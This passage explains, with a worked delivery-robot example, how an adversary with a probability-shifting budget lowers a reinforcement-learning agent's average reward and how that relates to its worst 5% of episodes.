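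Suppose the delivery robot normally delivers on time in 95% of episodes (reward 1), is late in 4% (reward 0) and falls in 1% (reward −1). Its average reward without an adversary is 0.94. An adversary with a budget of 20 can make the bad outcomes up to 20 times as likely, so that the robot is late in 80% of episodes and falls in 20%. The average reward drops to −0.2, which equals the average over the worst 5% of normal episodes. With a budget of 100, the robot always falls and the average reward is −1.

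A limit on how far the adversary may shift a position reading has no such interpretation, because it doesn't account for how likely each reading is. Godbout and colleagues' result requires known transition probabilities and an adversary that finds the best attack. A weaker adversary would make the worst 5% look better than it is. The score also depends on how harmful the designer judges a failure to be. If a fall counted as −100 instead of −1, the same robot with the same budget of 20 would score −20.
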